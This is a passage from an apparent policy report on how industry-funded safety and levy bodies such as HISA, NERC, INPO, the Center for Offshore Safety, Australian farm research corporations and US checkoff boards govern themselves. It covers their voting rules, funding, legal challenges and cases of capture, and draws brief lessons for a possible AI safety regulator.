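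The law's voting rules give industry more influence than four seats in nine suggest:

- The board can't act unless a majority of the independents, meaning three of the five, are present. If two independents miss a meeting that everyone else attends, industry outnumbers them by four to three.
- A budget more than 5% larger than the last one needs two-thirds of the board. That is six votes, so the independents need at least one from industry.
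- Removing a director also takes two-thirds, so neither group can purge the other.

The budget rule affects spending the most. Four industry members who vote together can limit budget growth to 5% a year, or about 28% over five years. They cannot stop the five independents from moving money between uses within that total.

### Who pays for racing safety, and what the money buys

HISA calculates each state's share of the budget from the number of starts it expects there. A start is one horse running in one race. A state's racing commission can collect the money however it likes, for example through fees on tracks or horse sales. If the state declines to collect it, HISA bills the industry there directly.

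The law leaves HISA to divide those direct bills "equitably", and a dispute over the meaning of that word went to court. HISA at first took purses, the prize money in each race, into account, so richer tracks paid more. As an invented example, suppose two tracks with 5,000 starts each must raise $3 million between them, and one offers four times as much prize money as the other. If the shares depend on starts, each track owes $1.5 million. If they depend on purses, the richer track owes $2.4 million and the poorer one $600,000. Churchill Downs, which had been billed about $2 million, challenged the purse formula, and in April 2026 a federal court in Kentucky found it "arbitrary and capricious". HISA has since moved to a charge per start, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an account by FBT Gibbons, a law firm with an equine practice.

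HISA spends most of its budget on drug testing and enforcing medication rules, which it contracts out to a unit run by a private testing company. Fines help fund HISA, so heavy penalties in one year can lower what the industry owes the next. FINRA restricts how it uses fines, which guards against the temptation to impose them to raise money.

Daily Racing Form (2026) reported that HISA has also started to fund research into sudden death, which is usually attributed to heart failure but is hard to explain in most cases. Sudden deaths made up 16% of racing deaths at HISA's tracks in the first quarter of 2026, and injuries to bones, joints and muscles made up 81%. A board that only wanted to protect trainers would have some reason to avoid this research, because it might implicate a common drug or training method, but it would also have a reason to fund it, because it might clear trainers of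 suspicion.

### Racehorse deaths inside and outside the rules

HISA's track-safety rules took effect in July 2022 and its drug rules in May 2023. Some tracks, including those in Louisiana, Texas and West Virginia, still operate outside the rules, mostly because of lawsuits. These tracks can be compared with the ones that operate under the rules.

| Year | Racing deaths per 1,000 starts, tracks under HISA's rules | US tracks outside them |
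|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.23 | 1.63 |
| 2024 | 0.90 | 1.76 |
| 2025 | 1.04 | 1.21 |

Horse Racing Nation's *Racing-related fatality rate at HISA tracks hits historic low* gives the figures for HISA's tracks in the first two years, and WAMC's *HISA's annual report finds racetracks under its auspices* (2025) gives those for the other tracks. HISA published both figures for 2025. Its chief executive, Lisa Lazarus, takes the continuing gap as evidence that strong national standards make racing safer.

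The national death rate was 2.00 in 2009, when record-keeping began. Lazarus told WAMC that the 2024 rate was 35% lower than when the safety programme started, which implies a starting rate of about 1.4. The rate had already fallen by about 30% before HISA had any rules. Lazarus acknowledged that the decline began well before HISA, and that some tracks outside its authority do as well as those under its rules.

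The gap also varies widely from year to year, from 0.40 deaths per 1,000 starts in 2023 to 0.86 in 2024 and 0.17 in 2025. It narrowed in 2025 mainly because the tracks outside the rules improved. Chance accounts for some of this variation. If those tracks held 40,000 starts a year (an assumed figure), they would have had about 70 deaths in 2024 and 48 in 2025. The difference between two such counts typically varies by about 11 through chance alone, so chance could explain a good part of the drop of 22, though probably not all of it. HISA's five-to-four board stayed the same throughout these years, while the death rate at its own tracks rose from 0.76 in the second quarter of 2024 to 1.24 a year later, according to HISA (2025), and then fell to 1.01 in the same quarter of 2026.

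The two groups of tracks differ in other ways too. HISA says that tracks outside its authority welcome people who have broken its rules or resist its oversight. If so, the rules may have moved some of the riskiest trainers and horses to those tracks, and the gap between the two groups would overstate how many horses the rules have saved.

The death rates are decent evidence that the law as a whole helped, but almost no evidence about whether the board's independent majority mattered. Congress introduced that majority in the same law as national rules, compulsory funding and a federal supervisor, so even a perfect measure of the rules' effect would not isolate the board's. A board with an industry majority might have adopted the same track inspections, since people in racing also want fewer televised horse deaths.

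### The grid's independent trustees

The electricity industry set its own reliability standards for decades, and compliance was voluntary. In August 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, and the failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Congress made reliability standards compulsory in 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces them, with oversight from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

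The 2005 law sets two requirements that are in tension. The reliability body's rules must assure its independence from the owners, operators and users of the grid, but they must also assure "fair stakeholder representation" in choosing its directors and balanced decision-making in its committees.

NERC keeps the industry off its board but gives it a vote on who sits there. Every trustee except the chief executive must be independent, which rules out anyone who works for a member company or has a financial interest that could reasonably seem to affect their judgment. A nominating committee draws up a list of candidates, and a committee of members elects the trustees from it. The members' committee represents about a dozen sectors, including investor-owned utilities, city-owned utilities, power generators, large and small customers, and governments.

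NERC's electorate is harder for one interest to control than FINRA's three classes of brokerage firm, because generators, customers and city utilities often disagree. But most of the electors come from companies that must obey NERC's rules, and a trustee who hopes for another term needs their support.

Electricity users ultimately fund NERC. It divides its costs among the utilities that serve them, mostly in proportion to the power each delivers, and FERC must approve the budget. No utility can shrink the budget by leaving, so the trustees have more freedom over spending than most boards that industry helps to elect. They spend the money on standards, inspections, forecasts of power shortages and a centre that warns utilities about cyberattacks.

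### How industry ballots shape the standards

The trustees have had much less freedom over the standards themselves. For most of NERC's history, a team made up mostly of industry engineers drafted each standard, and interested organisations had to approve it in a ballot before the trustees could adopt it.

The ballot sorts voters into ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators, large customers and small customers. Each segment counts equally if at least ten of its members vote. A segment with fewer voters gets a tenth of a full weight for each one. If *s* is the share of a segment's votes in favour and *w* is its weight, a standard passes when

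(sum of *w* × *s*) ÷ (sum of *w*) ≥ 2/3.

Suppose three segments oppose a standard unanimously and seven support it unanimously. With full turnout, the standard gets 7 ÷ 10, or 70%, and passes. Now suppose only five large customers and three small ones vote, all in favour. Their two segments count for 0.5 and 0.3, so the standard gets 5.8 ÷ 8.8, or 65.9%, and fails, even though no utility changed its vote. Customers have few specialists to spare for technical ballots, so a formula that looks balanced can favour companies with higher turnout.

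NERC had independent trustees on its board but still took years to require power plants to prepare for cold weather. In February 2011 a freeze in Texas and the Southwest knocked out many generators, and federal and NERC staff recommended that plants prepare better for winter. The advice stayed voluntary. Ten years later a worse storm forced long blackouts in Texas, where more than 200 people died. Compulsory rules on winter preparation took effect in 2023. Opposition from plant owners explains only part of the delay. Texas plants also had no assured way to recover the cost of equipment that they might need once in a decade.

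FERC can reject a standard or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it can't write the standard itself. In 2010 FERC objected that voters could block a standard it had ordered, and NERC then gave its trustees an emergency power to override them. The trustees first used this power in August 2024, for a rule on keeping solar, wind and battery equipment connected when the grid is disturbed. For most of NERC's history, then, the independent board controlled the budget, but the industry could veto much of what the budget was for.

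### Why nuclear executives inspect one another strictly

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and later that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They pay for it through dues, and their executives run its board.

INPO's teams, which include engineers on loan from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. Besides checking whether the plant meets federal rules, they look at how people work, including whether operators follow procedures and whether managers fix small faults. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a closed meeting. A bad grade is embarrassing there and also costs money, because the utilities' jointly owned insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when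 setting premiums.

Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* attributes the institute's strictness mainly to the fact that an accident at one nuclear utility hurts all the others. After Three Mile Island, every nuclear utility faced new rules, delays and public hostility, however well it had run its own plants. Federal law also requires every reactor operator in the country to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor.

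Simple arithmetic shows why this changes how an industry board votes. Suppose there are 20 companies. Strict inspection costs each of them $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident at its plants by 0.1 percentage points. An accident anywhere costs every company $500 million. (All these figures are invented.)

A company that adopts strict inspection alone saves an expected 0.001 × $500 million, or $500,000 a year, but pays $5 million for it. If all 20 companies adopt it, each still pays $5 million but saves 20 × $500,000, or $10 million. So each executive would refuse to act alone but vote for a rule that bound everyone. If an accident still cost the company responsible $500 million but cost each of the others only $100 million, each company would save only $2.4 million, and the executives would vote against the rule.

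On this account, the executives' seats did little harm because their companies' interests were unusually close to the public's. But an accident would also harm people who own no shares in a utility, so executives would still choose somewhat less safety than the public might want.

INPO has also depended on a strong public regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has its own inspectors at every plant and can shut a reactor down, which INPO cannot do. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had pressed the owner for years to improve the plant, with little success. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment of the company's managers, and the top executives soon left. INPO's criticism was tougher than the regulator's, but it had its full effect only after the commission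 closed the plant.

INPO's results look good. A typical American reactor had about seven emergency shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000. INPO wasn't responsible for all of this improvement, since over the same period federal rules tightened, operators gained experience, and plants that ran without interruption began to earn more in power markets. Inspectors from both INPO and the government also missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

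Outsiders can't easily judge INPO's work, because it keeps its plant reports secret. The usual defence is that staff admit mistakes more readily when those mistakes won't be made public. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold from the public the reports that INPO shares with it. The commission can still compare INPO's findings with those of its own inspectors. A secretive industry body would deserve much less trust if no regulator could check its findings in this way.

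### The offshore drillers' institute

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history. In January 2011 the presidential commission that investigated it recommended that the oil industry set up a safety institute, modeled mainly on the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to back up a stronger public regulator.

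The commission wanted this institute to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes many of the industry's technical standards and is also its main lobbyist. It thought the lobbying had compromised the standards. A body that lobbies Congress against costly rules has a conflict of interest if its own engineers conclude that those rules are needed. The commission also recognised that the nuclear model wouldn't transfer easily, because nuclear utilities had mostly served separate territories and could share information freely, whereas oil companies compete, guard their methods and rely on long chains of contractors.

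Two months later API created the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organization. Executives from oil producers, drilling contractors and service companies govern it. API says it keeps the Center apart from its lobbying, and has placed it with the staff who work on standards and certification. Members must have outside auditors check their safety-management systems, and the Center publishes combined incident figures. It doesn't send its own teams to grade each company's rigs, and no mutual insurer bases premiums on its findings.

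The Center has done useful work. Before 2010 the industry had no common programme for auditing safety management offshore, and federal regulators later let the Center accredit the auditors. But its budget pays for guidance, audit rules and shared data, which most members would welcome, and not for companies to inspect their rivals frankly. This may be because the lobby owns the Center. Another possible explanation is that members have too little at stake in one another's safety to want such inspections, so an independent institute might have had much the same budget. A spill costs the company responsible far more than it costs the others, even though the government responded to the 2010 spill by suspending all deepwater drilling for several months.

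| Body | Who pays | Who sits on the board | Who chooses them | Public regulator's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HISA | The racing industry, by number of starts | Five independents and four industry members without current stakes | The board, on an independent committee's advice | The FTC can change rules and review fines |
| NERC | Electricity users, through utilities | Independent trustees and the chief executive | A committee of industry, customers and governments | FERC approves standards and the budget |
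| INPO | Nuclear utilities | Utility executives | Member utilities | A separate regulator inspects and can close plants |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Offshore companies | Company executives | The industry, within API | A separate regulator requires audits |

AI developers resemble oil companies more than nuclear utilities in that they compete directly and have no common insurer. A disaster at one developer might still lead to new regulation for all of them. Executives on an industry board would vote partly according to how much their companies expected that regulation to cost.

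### Why a private board needs a supervisor that can change its rules

HISA has been in litigation for most of its existence. The central dispute is over the private nondelegation doctrine, which says Congress can't give government power to a private body unless a government agency stays in charge. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, that the private body must function "subordinately" to an agency with authority and surveillance over it.

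HISA failed that test in 2022. The FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the law, even if it thought the rule unwise. When HISA set limits on horseshoes, the FTC told people who objected that it had no power to question the choice. No official could overrule a private board's policy decision that bound thousands of people.

Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" HISA's rules, in wording taken from the law that governs the SEC and FINRA. Every appeals court that has since considered HISA's power to write rules has accepted it. Duncan explained that a private body can write the first draft as long as the agency can change it. The FTC has also used its new power to require HISA to submit its annual budget for approval, a control that the SEC lacks over FINRA.

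The courts still disagree about enforcement. HISA and its contractor can investigate, search stables, demand records and impose fines without asking the FTC. HISA can also sue to stop a violation. The FTC can overturn a penalty later, but the penalty usually applies in the meantime, and an accused person who settles may never reach the FTC. Duncan compared this arrangement to a city that let car enthusiasts with radar guns pull drivers over and ticket them, with the police reviewing the fines afterwards. In his view, the enthusiasts would be enforcing the law.

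The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, disagrees with the Fifth. It reasons that the law is not invalid on its face because the FTC could write rules to control every step of enforcement, for instance by forbidding overbroad demands for records. Judge Duncan of the Fifth Circuit replied that Congress gave the power to investigate and sue to HISA, and that an agency can't rewrite a statute by rule. The Sixth Circuit's argument is more practical, since FTC rules could address most of the abuses that worry the horsemen. The Fifth Circuit's argument is stronger on lawsuits, because the Act gives the FTC no role before or after HISA sues.

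The Fifth Circuit also explained why FINRA is in a safer position than HISA. The SEC can investigate brokers and enforce the rules itself, and it can take away FINRA's powers. It can also remove FINRA's directors for cause, whereas the FTC can't remove a HISA director. The court expressly left open whether FINRA is constitutional.

NERC's arrangement falls between the two. FERC can't rewrite a standard, but a standard takes effect only after FERC approves it on its merits, and a penalty can't take effect until at least 30 days after NERC reports it. INPO avoids the problem because it has no legal power over anyone.

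### Where the litigation stands

In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the earlier rulings on HISA and told the appeals courts to reconsider the cases in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. That decision upheld a private company's role in running a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. The company's projections had no effect until the Federal Communications Commission approved them. The commission also appointed the company's board and approved its budget, which the Court counted as signs of government control.

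After reconsidering their earlier rulings, the Sixth Circuit upheld HISA again in December 2025, and the Fifth Circuit again struck down its enforcement powers in June 2026. The Fifth Circuit put that decision on hold, so HISA kept operating, except in places such as Louisiana, where an injunction blocks it. The Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled when FBT Gibbons reviewed the cases in July. On 15 May 2026, Oklahoma and other states asked the Supreme Court to hear their appeal from the Sixth Circuit, and HISA responded on 28 August (Supreme Court, *Oklahoma v. United States*, 2026).

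A final court ruling against HISA's enforcement powers would disrupt its budget more than any change to its board could, because testing and enforcement take most of the money. Congress would then have to give the FTC control over that work, or the FTC would have to do the work itself, though it lacks the staff.

FINRA also faces legal challenges. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. In a newer suit, *Kielczewski v. SEC*, the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market litigation group, filed a brief that challenges FINRA more broadly. The group argues that FINRA's officials exercise executive power, so the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires them to be appointed by the president with the Senate's consent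 or, for lesser posts, in another way that Congress has authorised.

### What critics infer for AI

Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the foundation, applies its argument to AI in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* and concludes that there can't be a FINRA for AI because FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The courts have not gone that far. Even the Fifth Circuit rejected an Appointments Clause claim against HISA, on the ground that HISA is private and its directors are therefore not federal officers.

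Who appoints most of an AI safety body's board affects which constitutional limits apply to it. Under a 1995 Supreme Court decision about the passenger railway Amtrak, a corporation counts as part of the government if the government creates it by special law for public purposes and keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. An AI body could therefore fall under the Appointments Clause if its supervising agency chose most of the board. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the audit regulator's members as federal officers. If private parties choose most of the board, the body stays private and the nondelegation doctrine applies, so an agency must be able to control what the body does.

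A narrower conclusion than Morgan's seems safer. A compulsory AI body would need a supervisor that could reject or rewrite its rules on policy grounds. To satisfy the Fifth Circuit, the supervisor would also need to control the body's investigations, penalties and lawsuits. Thomas's plan for an AI regulator already includes part of this. A voluntary body like the proposed Standards Authority would not need such a supervisor, as long as no law made companies obey its rules.

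Putting working executives on an AI board could create another legal problem. The horsemen also argued that HISA let interested people regulate their competitors, which the Supreme Court condemned in a 1936 case about coal producers. They lost because they could not show that any director had a financial interest in doing so, which was very hard because the law bars such interests. A developer could show it much more easily if a rival's employee had voted to delay its model. FINRA has working brokers on its board and courts have not struck it down, but the SEC oversees it with powers that an AI supervisor might not get.

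## Farm research and promotion levies in Australia and the United States

Farmers in Australia and the United States pay compulsory levies for research and advertising meant to help them sell more or produce more cheaply, whereas brokers and racetracks pay for bodies that police them. Australia's farm bodies are a useful comparison because they raise money in much the same way as each other but choose their directors in two different ways. In the United States, industry members run the boards, and the main dispute is over who gets the contracts.

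### How Australia funds farm research

Australian grain growers pay a levy of about 1% of the value of most crops toward research. Few farmers would fund this research on their own, because neighbours can copy a better way of growing wheat and a small family business can seldom claim property rights over it. The federal agriculture department's *Submission on the draft report of the Productivity Commission inquiry* (DAFF, 2010) gives this as the reason for requiring all farmers to pay.

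The Australian government matches farm industries' research money dollar for dollar, up to 0.5% of the value of what each industry produces. Fifteen rural research and development corporations spend the combined money. According to the Australian Government's *Rural Research and Development Policy Statement*, the laws they operate under are meant to benefit both farmers and "the community in general".

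Some of these bodies are statutory corporations, and the agriculture minister appoints their directors. The minister first names a presiding officer, who forms a selection committee. The committee takes applications, judges candidates on their skills and recommends directors to the minister. It used to nominate only as many candidates as there were vacancies, so the minister could accept or refuse the list but not choose from it. In 2012 the government proposed that committees nominate more candidates than there were vacancies, and that committee members be independent people chosen for their skills instead of representatives of farm groups.

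The rest are industry-owned companies. Levy payers who register as members vote on the directors, often after a committee has vetted the candidates. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, several industries moved to this model because they wanted one body to handle both research and marketing.

### Grain and wool compared

The Grains Research and Development Corporation (GRDC) is the largest of the statutory corporations. Australian Wool Innovation is a company with seven directors. Both rely on growers' levies and matching public money.

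| | GRDC | Australian Wool Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses directors | The minister, on a selection committee's advice | Growers who hold shares |
| Who sets the levy | The government, advised by a growers' organisation | Growers, in a vote every three years |
| Programme spending | All on research, development and extension (getting results to farmers) | Roughly half on marketing, the rest on research, development and extension |
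| Use of reserves | Needs government approval | The board decides |

The two bodies differ most in how much they spend on marketing, but how they choose directors doesn't explain this difference. For many years the law barred statutory corporations from marketing, and it now allows them to do so only if the industry asks for it and agrees to pay. Neither body may spend the government's matching money on marketing.

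Elections give wool growers limited control over the board because many levy payers cannot vote for directors. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Accountability and representation*, the wool company told a Senate inquiry that it had 55,964 levy payers. Of these, 40,446 had paid enough to vote on the levy, but only 26,596, fewer than half of the total, had become shareholders and could vote on directors.

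In the levy vote, growers get one vote for each $100 they have paid in levies over three years. (Sums in the Australian half of this section are in Australian dollars.) Crookwell Gazette's *WoolPoll will go to a preference count* (2018) reported that only 28.67% of eligible growers took part that year, but they held 55.92% of the votes. On average, growers who voted therefore had about three times as many votes as those who didn't. Large producers decide most of these polls, so research that would mainly help small farms has little support.

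Grain growers have the opposite complaint, that GRDC isn't accountable enough to them. Consultants told GRDC in a review that it answered more to ministers than to growers, and one grower objected that its directors never have to face levy payers in an open process. But the selection committee doesn't keep farmers off the board. The present chair, Sharon Starick, farms in South Australia. GRDC's *Modern Slavery Statement* (2025) gives the corporation's purpose as creating "enduring profitability for Australian grain growers". A minister looking for people with skills in grain research will mostly find people who have spent their careers in the grain industry.

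The two bodies have also handled savings differently. Alsop (2026) reported that GRDC's cash reserves were due to reach $836.4 million under the 2026–27 federal budget. Its yearly expenses are around $307 million, according to an estimate in Grain Central, so the reserves would cover more than two and a half years of spending. Growers had complained about the reserves a decade earlier, when GRDC held up to $200 million and some farmers were borrowing to pay the levy. The wool company admitted to its growers before a levy vote that its reserves were excessive, and promised to spend $15 million of them, then $12 million, then $9 million.

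GRDC's reserves probably have more to do with its need for government permission to run a deficit than with how the minister picks directors. Good harvests also bring in levies faster than GRDC can sensibly start research projects. Still, an elected board that must soon ask growers for money has an obvious reason to return some of it or put it to use.

### The Productivity Commission's findings

In 2010 the Australian government asked the Productivity Commission, its independent economic adviser, to review the corporations. The Commission's *Rural Research and Development Corporations inquiry report* (2011) found that the corporations spent nearly $490 million a year, of which taxpayers supplied just under $220 million, or about 45%. It credited farmers' involvement with keeping money away from research of little practical value and getting results into use faster.

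The Commission's main criticism was that taxpayers were subsidising the wrong research. Much of the work was so useful to producers that they had good financial reasons to pay for all of it themselves, while the system did not cater well for broader research, such as work on land and water that no single industry would pay for. The criticism applied to the model as a whole, including both statutory corporations and companies. The statutory corporations chose their directors for skill, yet only the fisheries corporation largely escaped the criticism, which suggests that choosing directors this way was not enough to bring in wider benefits.

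The Commission wanted to halve the matching cap over ten years, from 0.5% of production to 0.25%, and to add 20 cents for every dollar that farmers paid above the cap. If an industry produces $1 billion a year and pays $5 million for research, the government adds $5 million under the existing rule. Under the Commission's rule, it would add $3 million, made up of $2.5 million to match the farmers' first $2.5 million and $500,000 for the rest. If the farmers then paid another $1 million, the government would add nothing more under the existing rule, but $200,000 under the Commission's.

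The money saved would have helped pay for a new corporation, Rural Research Australia, to fund research that didn't belong to any single industry. Its board would have included a senior federal agriculture official, a state official and a chair from one of the existing corporations, with the minister appointing the rest. The other corporations, except the fisheries one, could then have concentrated on research that directly helped the farmers who paid levies. In effect, the Commission preferred to give wider research its own budget and board rather than ask farmers' boards to give it more priority.

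It was much more cautious about adding government appointees to the existing boards. It advised letting the government appoint one director to fill gaps in skills and improve communication, but only if the corporation asked for one. For the companies, this director could not be a serving federal public servant. One director among seven or nine would seldom change a vote if the others agreed, and a corporation that disliked the government's priorities would never have to ask for one.

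On the day it released the report, the Australian Government (2011) refused to halve the cap. It said the cut might endanger its partnership with industry, and pointed to 295 submissions that overwhelmingly supported the existing model. Many of those who write to such inquiries receive or pay the money, so their support is weak evidence that the public was getting good value. In its final response the following year, the government also rejected Rural Research Australia and chose instead to make the existing corporations report on how they worked together. It agreed "in principle" about government directors but settled for a non-voting observer from the agriculture department at some board meetings.

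One of the department's two arguments against the Commission was that farmers might respond to a lower match by cutting their own levies or moving money from research to marketing. Several industries had set their levies to collect exactly the amount the government would match, which suggests that the match did influence them. If farmers in the example above cut their payment to $2.5 million, total research funding would fall to $5 million, not $8 million. The Commission instead expected private contributions to rise modestly. The government never made the change, so neither prediction was tested.

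The department's other argument was that the same project often has both private and public benefits. Research on preventing soil erosion raises farmers' yields and keeps rivers cleaner, and it is hard to calculate how much of it taxpayers should pay for. This argument is sound for soil research, but much weaker for a problem that farmers cause and others suffer. Grain Producers Australia's *Submission to the Productivity Commission Inquiry into Rural Research and Development Corporations* (2010) also rejected a separate corporation.

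The Commission noticed that the statutory corporations could also influence growers' organisations, which advise on levies and are supposed to hold the corporations to account. It therefore asked the government to check that these organisations did not depend too heavily on money from the corporations.

### The 2018 review of the wool company

By 2018 Wal Merriman, the chair of Australian Wool Innovation, had been on its board for 14 years. He had attracted national attention the year before by secretly watching a focus group of wool growers from behind a one-way mirror. The company already had to have an outside review every three years, and in June 2018 the accounting firm EY delivered its *Independent Review of Australian Wool Innovation Limited* to the government, with 82 recommendations.

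The lead reviewer, Andrew Metcalfe, concluded that several directors had inherent conflicts of interest and lacked independence, according to Sheep Central (2018). Some conflict is hard to avoid on a board that growers elect from among themselves. A director who breeds rams, for instance, has a stake in what kind of sheep the company recommends based on its research. EY also judged that the company chose its nomination committee in an inappropriate way.

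EY proposed a new nomination committee, a board selected for its skills and a ten-year limit on each director's service. Stock Journal's *What next for AWI?* reports that EY also wanted more openness about proxy votes. Shareholders sign these over to someone else, and a chair who collects enough of them can influence an election. The changes would have moved the elected board somewhat closer to the statutory model while keeping the growers' vote.

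The agriculture minister, David Littleproud, asked the company to implement all 82 recommendations. It accepted the vast majority, and a year later Australian Wool Innovation's *AWI well progressed with Review of Performance implementation* (2019) reported an implementation rate of 76%. Merriman gave up the chair in November 2018, and Colette Garnsey, a former department-store executive, took over. There is little public evidence that the review, which focused mainly on other matters, changed the balance between research and marketing.

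Growers affected the budget more that month than the reviewers did. They voted to cut the levy from 2% of wool income to 1.5%, which reduced the money raised at any given wool price by a quarter. Anger at the board may have contributed, but wool prices were at record highs, so the lower rate still raised a good deal of money.

The latest vote, in 2024, took place when prices were much lower. The board asked growers to return to 2% (Sim 2024, *Australian growers' WoolPoll vote maintains levy at 1.5pc*). On first preferences, 37.85% of votes were for 2%, 37.35% for 1.5%, and the remaining 24.8% for 1% or nothing. Votes for the least popular rates then moved to those growers' next choices, and 1.5% won with 55.8%. The board would have got its increase if the rate with the most first preferences had won. The 1.5% rate was also the median choice, since 24.8% of votes were for less and 37.85% for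 more. The next vote is due in 2027.

The ballot always includes a levy of zero, so although no single grower can withhold payment, growers acting together could close the company down. Brokers and racetracks have no legal way to do this to their regulators. A board in this position has to keep showing growers what they get for their money, and marketing and quick practical results are easier to show than research that might be useful in 15 years. The Productivity Commission's draft report in 2010 criticised the corporations in general for favouring short-term, low-risk projects.

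### One dollar of the beef checkoff

American farm levies are called checkoffs because farmers once ticked a box on a form to take part, according to *Got Agricultural Research and Promotion Programs* (2018) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Payment is now compulsory. The system has grown from about $250 million a year across 11 active boards in 1992, according to GAO's *Agricultural Marketing* (1993), to more than $885 million across 22 programmes in 2016.

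A rancher who sells a cow pays $1, and the next owner pays another $1 if they resell it. In most states a state beef council collects the dollar. It may keep up to 50 cents for its own programmes and sends the rest to the national Cattlemen's Beef Board.

The Beef Board has about 100 members, all cattle producers or importers, and no seats are reserved for consumers. The Agriculture Secretary appoints the members, but only from names put forward by industry organisations, often the cattlemen's association in each state. The Secretary can reject a nominee but can't appoint someone from outside the industry, such as a nutritionist or an economist.

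A smaller body, the Beef Promotion Operating Committee, decides which projects get the money. Ten of its 20 members come from the Beef Board and ten from the Federation of State Beef Councils. The Federation is part of the National Cattlemen's Beef Association (NCBA), a trade association that also lobbies Congress for ranchers. When all 20 members attend, a contract needs votes from both groups to pass, so the Federation's members can block any project they all oppose.

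The law limits contracts to established, national, industry-governed nonprofit organisations. Few qualify, and NCBA has usually won well over half of the money. If 45 of the 50 cents in the national share go to contracts and NCBA wins two-thirds of that, it gets 30 cents of each dollar a rancher pays. A state council can also pass some of its half to the Federation, so NCBA's share may be larger.

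Checkoff money cannot legally be spent on lobbying, and the National Cattlemen's Beef Association (NCBA) keeps separate accounts for its policy work. Its checkoff contracts still help its lobbying, legally, by covering part of the shared overhead. Suppose, for illustration, that an office and its support staff cost $3 million a year and checkoff projects take up 70% of the work. The checkoff would pay $2.1 million, and the policy side would pay $900,000 for an office it might not be able to afford alone. The association also gains contacts, standing and staff experience, which can't be divided between the accounts.

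Ranchers approved the checkoff in 1988, but unlike Australian wool growers, they don't vote on it regularly. Opponents who wanted a new vote needed signatures from 10% of cattle producers, more than 88,000 people, and their petition fell short in 2021.

Ranchers also cannot easily refuse to pay for advertising they dislike. In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that beef advertisements are the government's own speech, because the Agriculture Department controls the message and can reject any part of it. The First Amendment therefore gave dissenting ranchers no right to withhold their dollar. The checkoff survived legally as a government programme, although its supporters defend it politically as one that ranchers run for themselves.

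### The audits

In 2010 an accounting firm working for the Beef Board found that NCBA had charged the checkoff for some unrelated costs, and NCBA repaid about $217,000. The Agriculture Department's inspector general then examined the Beef Board's relations with its contractors and concluded, in a report issued in 2013 and reissued in 2014, that they complied with the law. The two findings can both be right, because the inspector general was checking compliance with rules that let a trade association's affiliates sit on the committee that awards the association's contracts.

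A 2012 audit by the inspector general found weak supervision across the checkoffs, and the department responded by writing standard procedures. GAO's *Agricultural Promotion Programs* (2017) examined how these were working in a sample of eight programmes. The department had reviewed subcontracts in only one of the eight. Money can pass from a board to a contractor and then to a subcontractor, so an official who reads only the main contract may not know who received it. Only four of the programmes had posted all their key documents online.

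The campaign group Farm Action complained in its *Checkoff Reform Bills Fact Sheet* (2022) that the department had taken few steps to fix these problems. GAO now lists all five of its recommendations as implemented, including one to review a sample of subcontracts. These changes make misuse easier to catch, but none of the recommendations concerned who sits on the boards or who may win a contract.

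GAO also reviewed the economic studies that each programme must commission every five years. The studies found average benefits between $2.14 and $17.40 for each dollar spent. GAO warned that some studies ignored advertising for competing foods, which could make the benefits look too large. If beef and pork advertisements take customers from each other, studies of both programmes can report gains even though farmers as a whole gain little. The studies also measure only producers' gains, so a high return doesn't show that the public benefited.

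### The egg board's campaign against an egg-free rival

The American Egg Board has 18 members, all from the egg industry. The Agriculture Secretary appoints them from industry nominations. In 2013 a small Californian company, Hampton Creek, began selling Just Mayo, an egg-free spread. The law forbids checkoffs from disparaging other farm products, but the board's staff treated Just Mayo as a threat.

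In September 2015 the Guardian published emails that two researchers had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The emails showed that the board's chief executive, Joanne Ivy, had accepted a consultant's offer to try to stop the grocery chain Whole Foods from selling Just Mayo. The attempt failed. The board also used a public relations firm to counter the company and paid food bloggers to promote eggs. Ivy retired that autumn, earlier than planned. The Agriculture Department reviewed the affair, concluded in 2016 that some staff conduct had been inappropriate, and called for more training.

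The board's membership did not directly cause the campaign, since staff ran it and the emails contain no formal vote to attack a competitor. It may have contributed indirectly, because a director who answers to 18 people from the egg industry will hear many worries about lost sales, and no member had a reason to ask whether an egg-free company was being treated fairly. The Agriculture Department supervises the board closely and should have asked, but some of its staff knew of the board's concerns about the product and did not stop the campaign.

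Outsiders learned of the campaign only because they could get the board's emails through freedom-of-information requests. In a 2016 report, the House Appropriations Committee urged the Department of Agriculture to treat checkoff boards as exempt from such requests, on the grounds that industry funds them.

### The reform bills

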